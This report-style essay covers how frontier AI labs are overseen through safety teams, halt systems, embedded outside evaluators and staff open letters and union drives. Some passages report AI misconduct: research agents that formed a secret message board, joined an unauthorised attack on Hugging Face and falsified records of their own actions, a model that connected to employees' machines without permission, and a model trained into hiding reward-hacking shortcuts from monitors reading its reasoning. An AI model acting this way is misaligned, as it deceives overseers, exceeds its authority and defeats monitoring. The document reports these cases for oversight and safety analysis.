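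At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer nearly has a veto if both signatures are necessary. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the job in 2024, so that power belonged to a senior executive, not to the safety researchers. The researchers can make their disagreement known in other ways. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with a critique by an internal team assigned to look for flaws in its argument. A long report can also help management justify carrying on. In August 2026 Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in arguing that it did not need to pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

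The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "alert thresholds" to warn developers before a model reaches a critical capability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal councils review and approve the response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, the developers must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company can't release the model generally until the appropriate internal body approves the case. On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, because reviewers can delay a launch by withholding approval. But the councils are part of Google's management structure, so their independence depends on the executives above them.

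### OpenAI's new checks and its halt system

Companies designed most of these procedures around public release, so reviewers could easily have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face incident. In November 2026 OpenAI described a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves to use by customers.

A research model is supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but once employees start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, according to 日本時事新聞. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision to allow staff use at any stage, under the supervision of the Foundation's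 safety committee. The group also makes one decision itself, which is whether to publish an incident when employees disagree.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The documentation would cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. Ideally it would be a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. For now, the requirement gives safety researchers a reason to ask for evidence before a run continues, but it doesn't specify how much would be enough.

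The containment failure on 20 September showed why someone also needs to be able to stop a run quickly. Monitoring took up to 15 minutes to detect that a research agent was sending questions to an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, the job ran five times as long as the rule allowed.

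The company has since built a central system to make stopping easier. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs permission whenever it asks the model for more output, and after a halt order the system refuses. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions. Researchers don't have to build a stop button into their own programs, and they can't keep a job running by leaving one out. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, requests are refused by default.

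The 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives, so the system saves little time if a person spends two hours deciding whether to give the order. If staff had kept to the 30-minute limit in September and Control Room had been in place, the job would have stopped within about 49 minutes of going wrong, instead of nearly three hours. The AI models that monitor research jobs can also pause a job without a human decision if the risk is serious enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). This is the closest that safety work at OpenAI comes to an automatic veto, but it applies to running jobs, not product launches.

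OpenAI has also reorganized the people who do this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle separate dangers. Specialists may know each danger better, but they could miss a risk that combines several. Much also now depends on whether Jain can get the chief executive to listen.

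### The Superalignment team's computing power

A promise of resources does little for a safety team if someone else can refuse each request. In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

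Both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In The New Yorker in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1 to 2 percent.

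The wording of the pledge makes it hard to calculate how far OpenAI fell short. The 20 percent applied to the computing power the company had in July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the total was tripling every year, 20 percent would have become about 8 percent by the following May, still several times what the former staff described. But the pledge could also have meant a fixed amount, equal to a fifth of one year's computing power, spread evenly over four years. In that case, the team would have been due 5 percent at first and only about 2 percent by May. A safety team negotiating a budget needs to settle which chips it will get, in which months, and who can turn down a request.

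OpenAI shifted resources towards safety after the Hugging Face incident, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). When it moved research jobs onto more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first, while many other jobs waited.

### When the schedule won

Safety teams are often shorter on time than on chips. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week before launching the model that May. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

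In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week, while one tester had been given six months for the earlier GPT-4. OpenAI argued that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is a fair point about automated tests, but it is less convincing for work in which human experts try one approach, learn from it and try another. The testers were anonymous, and the newspaper did not show that OpenAI had missed a catastrophic capability because of the shorter testing. It did show that the launch date limited the time for testing, even though the results were supposed to determine when the model was released.

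A company can also hear a warning before a release and give it too little weight. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The model turned out to flatter people and encourage bad ideas, and within three days the company began withdrawing the update. OpenAI later admitted that it had made the wrong call and promised to let such concerns about behaviour block future launches, even when test results were good.

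Some accounts describe releases that bypassed the reviewers. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved the test. Later, according to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati that the company's lawyers had decided GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review, but the executive in charge of legal affairs did not know where he had got that idea. Altman has denied trying to deceive the directors. If the accounts are right, the safety board's formal power was useless when managers could decide which releases it reviewed.

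Google's reviewers faced similar pressure. The company held back a chatbot for years, partly because of worries about safety and fairness, but hurried to release Bard after ChatGPT succeeded. In March 2023, two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch, according to The New York Times. Their director, Jen Gennai, reportedly removed their recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether the launch went ahead. Google released Bard as a limited experiment, which the newspaper attributed to these debates, so the reviewers may have changed the form of the launch though they could not stop it.

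### When the safety team won

Safety staff have also delayed releases. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and the company cannot recall it once people have copied it, so the testers had an unusually strong argument for waiting. Staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" threshold, and OpenAI released the model in August. The extra tests did not change that conclusion, but they gave OpenAI better evidence for its decision.

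OpenAI stopped its own employees from using another new model, built to work on long tasks, after it took unauthorised actions. The company built new safeguards and tested them by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one case they missed, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, connected to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. The replay covered only kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new ones. But staff had a definite test to apply before the model came back into use, and no paying customer was waiting for it.

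Outsiders can't assume that a safety team is behind every delay. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that in June 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A safety researcher may also have wanted a staggered release, but the government's request is enough to explain it.

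### Research that supports a rule

Safety researchers without a veto can still change what a company does by showing that a common practice backfires. Google reported an example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. During one training run, Google meant to penalise a model for earning a good score through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

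The model discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had taught the model to hide some of what it was doing, so its reasoning would have falsely reassured anyone who read it. Google cited this result as a reason for its rule against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

Such a rule takes little effort to follow and applies to every later training run, including those that nobody on the safety team has time to inspect. It also matters at OpenAI, because its monitoring relies partly on models' written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. One accidental experiment cannot establish how strong the effect would be in other models, but it shows that a drop in openly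 discussed shortcuts is poor evidence of better behaviour.

### Ten people on the inside

"Ten people on the inside", a 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris, considers what safety researchers can do in a company that barely supports them. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies ways to limit the harm from untrustworthy AI. He imagines a frontier lab whose leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but do not take seriously the danger that their own models might work against them. About ten employees do take that danger seriously, and they are fairly free to try things as long as leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them.

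This limits them to measures that need few resources and hardly disturb anyone else's work. Shlegeris sometimes pictures the group having 3 percent of the company's computing power. The group can build something complicated for its own use, but anything other teams have to adopt must be simple, because they will drop it if it slows them down. He thinks the ten can still collect evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, add some protections, and work on making a model trustworthy enough to take over more of the safety work.

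Shlegeris believes that ten such people could substantially reduce the risk if they chose their projects well. Many more worried people work outside the company and could develop methods for them that need few resources. If several companies are about equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research that serves the whole field to people at more careful companies. If their company is well ahead, researchers at careful rivals should perhaps put less effort into their own models and more into work that the leader could adopt.

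Researchers with inside knowledge of large AI companies replied that he overrates such a group's influence. One objected that almost anything useful disrupts someone else's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone, and in a company of more than a thousand people, information spreads poorly even when nobody is trying to hide it. This critic conceded that the group could probably monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact, especially if the same analysis gave managers information they wanted.

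The team's budget for computing power is also in doubt. Ten people among a thousand researchers would get 1 percent if it were divided equally. A colleague of Shlegeris argued for more, because some of the team's projects would be easy to justify on other grounds. The critic thought 0.3 percent more likely, since safety research often needs fewer chips and the company would value it less. Three percent looks optimistic given that former staff of the Superalignment team put its share at 1 to 2 percent, even though it had a public pledge and a co-founder in charge.

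OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. At that rate, a group with 3 percent of a company's computing power could monitor jobs that use 15 percent of it, if the group did nothing else. A group with 0.3 percent could monitor jobs that use 1.5 percent. Monitoring that uses less computing power could cover more jobs but might also miss more problems.

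Shlegeris accepted that at least some of the ten would need political skill that is unusual among safety researchers, and his critics doubted that ten people chosen at random would accomplish much. Managers could also stop hiring people who worry about AI risk if they come to see such people as troublemakers, or they could move the most important work to a small trusted circle. The company may also prevent the group from publishing any evidence of danger it finds.

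OpenAI's experience partly supports both sides. Before July 2026 the company already monitored its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, but not every job in which a model used tools. After the Hugging Face incident, management extended the monitoring within weeks and accepted delays that a small safety team could hardly have imposed on its own. The critics are probably right that ten people can't get a company to accept much in an ordinary month. But an incident can suddenly make management accept much more, and a company can act faster if someone has already built a working version of what it needs.

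## Outside evaluators working inside the company

A safety team that finds evidence of danger may be unable to show it to anyone outside the company, because managers can overrule the team's members, keep their results confidential or fire them. Rivals and regulators hear the company's promises but cannot check them, so a competitor has little reason to match a pause it cannot confirm.

An embedded evaluator comes from an outside body, works inside the company with access like an employee's, and reports on the company's safety. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan to slow the field. He wanted them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

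Companies had let outsiders test their models long before this. OpenAI, for example, has given outside groups early versions since GPT-4. But many of these tests happened shortly before release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why late tests miss problems. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

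### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Like outside evaluators at an AI company, they work inside the business and see problems before the public does, but they also have legal powers. In the United States, examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove an executive. The bank can't make the examiners leave, and it must pay fees for their supervision.

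METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its findings. It cannot give orders, so publicity is its main source of influence. The rules on what a company may remove from a report therefore matter far more than they would at a bank.

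Legal powers have not protected bank examiners from capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who need an AI company's permission to work inside it have even more reason to be deferential.

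### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which investigates how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside them). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail.

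| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Continuing assessment of risks and safety practices | Separate projects, each with an agreed scope |
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Depends on the project; Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | The groups publish their own findings, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
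| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Payment | METR's policy is to take no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Ending | Anthropic can withdraw access | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months; more time needs OpenAI's agreement |

At Anthropic, the METR team has company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI gives its evaluators what each project requires. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Apollo has six people testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and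 that no model tried to do so while staff were using it.

Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce must get OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any extra access, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

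Transluce's agreement also strengthens OpenAI's board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter leads, will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. The committee will therefore have some information that the chief executive doesn't control, which the directors lacked in 2023.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed all four agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge on 12 September to match Anthropic and give evaluators employee-level access.

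Anthropic has a weaker arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. One of Anthropic's criteria for evaluators is that they not depend on it financially, yet it will pay Accenture. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth no matter who pays for the evaluation.

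Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX appear to have no public arrangement like METR's. Google DeepMind and Meta, but not SpaceX, joined Anthropic and OpenAI in an earlier study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and approved what METR could disclose. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarises the conclusion that models at all four companies had the means to start a small "rogue deployment", running without permission in pursuit of their own goals. Under the White House accord, Google, Meta and SpaceX must each appoint an outside auditor by 31 December, but an auditor who visits occasionally and reports only to the board could apparently satisfy this requirement.

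### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident was the hardest test so far for outside investigators. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them the contents of the agents' secret message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth.

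Before the investigation, people had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR put the number at about 700, out of roughly 1,200 that had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some agents had also worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them apparently small trials.

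The investigators could also check whether OpenAI was showing them enough, which nobody could have done by reading OpenAI's own report. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they noted the gap in their draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. The investigators then took 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

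The evaluators couldn't question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. Their agreement covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were effective.

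They also had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model. METR did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule out that it had. They did catch it glossing over an agent's plainly deceptive act.

Because of the limit on dates, the investigators did not examine a serious management failure, which OpenAI disclosed itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Three days later, agents rebuilt the board. Unlike investigators who arrive after an attack, an evaluator who had been working inside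 the company since the spring might have heard about the May sighting at the time and asked who else knew.

After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to evaluations like those that led to it, and calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also built more isolated environments, clarified who can stop or restart a run, and began training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

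These changes are hard to credit to METR. Although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment "informed its own analysis", OpenAI had halted the riskiest work before the investigators arrived, and it announced its training pause eight days before they published. The investigators had not assessed the repairs.

### A threshold and a redacted report

METR's work at Anthropic led to something closer to a disagreement. In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain: Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

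The difference matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR may have influenced Anthropic's decision to acknowledge in its share filing that it had met the threshold, or Anthropic may simply have responded to the same rising numbers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

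Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company argued that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious concern for anyone who fears a race, but a company would give the same reason if it wanted to hide an embarrassing result. METR's main protection was its right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the redactions affected its findings.

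That assessment began in August, before Anthropic announced the October arrangement, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. If the promise of narrow redactions makes much difference, METR's later reports should contain more evidence.

### Goodwill, capture and borrowed credibility

METR has acknowledged that it depends on companies' goodwill. It wrote in a footnote to its Hugging Face report that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Bank examiners can be blunter because they don't need an invitation. Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. That may have become harder at OpenAI in October, when a researcher who had been in contact with METR was dismissed over a disputed breach of trust.

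METR is better protected against financial pressure because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating if it lost access to a company. But it has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

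Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know each other. Accenture can draw on people from outside that group, but the company pays it. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods may help with the problem of people moving between jobs at evaluators and labs, but they can't do much about old friendships.

Evaluators may also make a company look safer than it is. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company has a serious problem, and its evaluators would find it four times out of five. If they publish everything they find, a clean report lowers that chance to about 5 percent. If redactions or tact keep half of their findings out of the report, a clean report lowers it only to about 13 percent. The report is still useful, but a reader who assumes full disclosure will be far too reassured.

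Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Making evaluators fully independent would not solve this problem. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case but writes in a personal capacity, wants the evidence made public so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer, in which companies make specific safety claims and evaluators try to disprove them. One clear case of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute a claim that this never happens, while failing to find such a case would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

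These objections matter less when the question is a simple matter of fact. An evaluator with access to the records can confirm in a sentence, without revealing how the model works, whether a company has stopped a training run or kept a model from its staff for 14 days. This is also what a rival most needs to know before it slows down. Embedded evaluators may therefore be able to check promises about pace well before anyone can certify that a model is safe.

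### What a serious disagreement would reveal

None of the disputes made public so far has required a company to give up much. A serious dispute might start if evaluators concluded that a training run was unsafe and the company wanted to continue. The first sign to look for would be prompt publication of that conclusion in the evaluators' own words, but a change to a decision the company had already made would matter even more. Apollo Research warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on such decisions.

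How the company treated the evaluators afterwards would be just as informative. If it cut their access or replaced them with a friendlier group, every other evaluator would learn that a critical report could bring the same result. If it delayed the model and kept them on, the evaluators would have shown that they can influence a company without having legal power over it. Years without a dispute would reveal little about their influence, just as a veto that is never used reveals little about a board's power.

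At OpenAI, the public might never hear of the dispute. METR negotiated the right to write about the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack, but under its current terms Transluce could report its findings on such a model only to OpenAI and the Foundation's safety committee.

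## Open letters and other joint action by staff

Outside evaluators can work in a lab only while its managers allow it. Employees are harder to shut out, because the company can't train a model without them. Managers can easily ignore one researcher who objects to a decision, but several hundred who might leave together could damage the business.

### Where the bargaining power comes from

Few people can do frontier research, and every lab would like to hire them away from its competitors. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's human resources team worries so much about losing researchers that the lab hasn't laid anyone off in years. A threat to resign is believable when a competitor would offer a similar job.

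Labs pay employees partly in shares, which weakens this power. Employees receive the shares over several years and forfeit them if they leave early, so they usually have a reason to put off leaving for a few more months. Those who own shares also lose money if a protest slows the company down. Steinhorn thinks such pay helps explain why only 3.7 percent of American computer and mathematical workers belong to a union, compared with 10 percent in other industries.

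Staff can also lose their jobs over joint action. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. By July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers were asking for protection from layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. Workers who fear losing their jobs are in a poor position to threaten to resign.

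As a company grows, it can more easily do without any one employee. The 745 OpenAI employees who forced the board to give way in November 2023 were 97 percent of the staff. By July 2026, about 10,500 people listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn, and 745 employees would have been 7 percent of that group.

AI may eventually weaken the bargaining power of staff more than anything else. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Research involves much more than writing code, but the more research the models can do, the longer a company could keep working through a walkout. DeepMind's union organisers told Steinhorn that this was a reason to act now, before managers could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable.

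### Project Maven and the pledge that followed

The best-known success came in 2018, before the current race. Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and rule out building technology for war. Several resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later it published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

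The employees got the specific decision they had asked for, and press accounts at the time linked it to their protest. But the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, and the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

The pledge lasted six years and eight months, until Google removed it in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for AI leadership when they explained the new principles. Staff had less power to resist by then. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites current and former employees who said that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining position since 2018.

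### Support for Anthropic across company lines

In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, employees at competing companies took Anthropic's side. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models, The Decoder reported. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google also signed a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". A separate coalition, which included unions and spoke for workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, made a similar appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

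The joint letter asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Its signatories believed the Pentagon was telling each company that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. By March nearly 900 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

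Employees learned from the letter where their counterparts stood, but it did not bind either company's management. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. In the spring, more than 600 Google employees signed another letter asking their company not to let the military use its models on classified networks. Google still signed an agreement allowing the military to use them for "any lawful purpose".

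Google's staff had made a similar demand in 2018 and won. This time fewer signed, and the Pentagon had just labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing. Several competitors had accepted similar terms, so refusing would have set Google apart from most of the industry. A Google spokeswoman said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Her statement of policy was close to what the February letter asked for, but it was not a refusal to sell.

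### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London are seeking union recognition because they have concluded that they need something more permanent than a letter. Their campaign began when Google removed the weapons pledge. In May 2026, DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite. Only existing CWU members could vote, and the union has not published how many there were.

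The employees wanted Google to restore the pledge, stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, create an independent ethics body, and give staff the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The wider campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the staff. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. Employees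 expect the vote in the coming months.

Even if DeepMind's staff win union recognition, the law may not give them much say over AI. Britain's compulsory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more, and DeepMind's managers argue that employees can't use it to negotiate over contracts or technologies. A recognised union could still organise people and make a refusal to work more credible. It would also protect its members better than a list of signatures can. But to get the ethics body or the right to refuse, it would have to persuade Google to discuss them.

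DeepMind's staff have made more progress on a narrower demand. Two researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). They found a promise never to criticise the company, even after leaving, and petitioned managers to remove it. In early November, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that Google had dropped the clause for new recruits but not from existing contracts. Steinhorn writes that by December the company was looking at changing those too. The petition, the resignations and the bad publicity came within weeks of each other, so nobody can say which mattered most. Google also gave up very little, since it said it had no plans to enforce the clause.

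The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example. One of them told Steinhorn that fear of catastrophe might be enough to start a union in the United States, because employees there worry more about human extinction than about military contracts.

### The 2026 letter on pacing

Those worries led employees of several labs to publish a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement had more signatures than the February letter supporting Anthropic. The employees' only request was that the American government back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

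The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and they did not specify the tools or when anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, and the total later reached 1,386. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of signatures from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

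| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The share of staff who signed was small even at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. Many of the others may not have seen the letter by then or may never sign such things, so they didn't necessarily disagree with it. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee.

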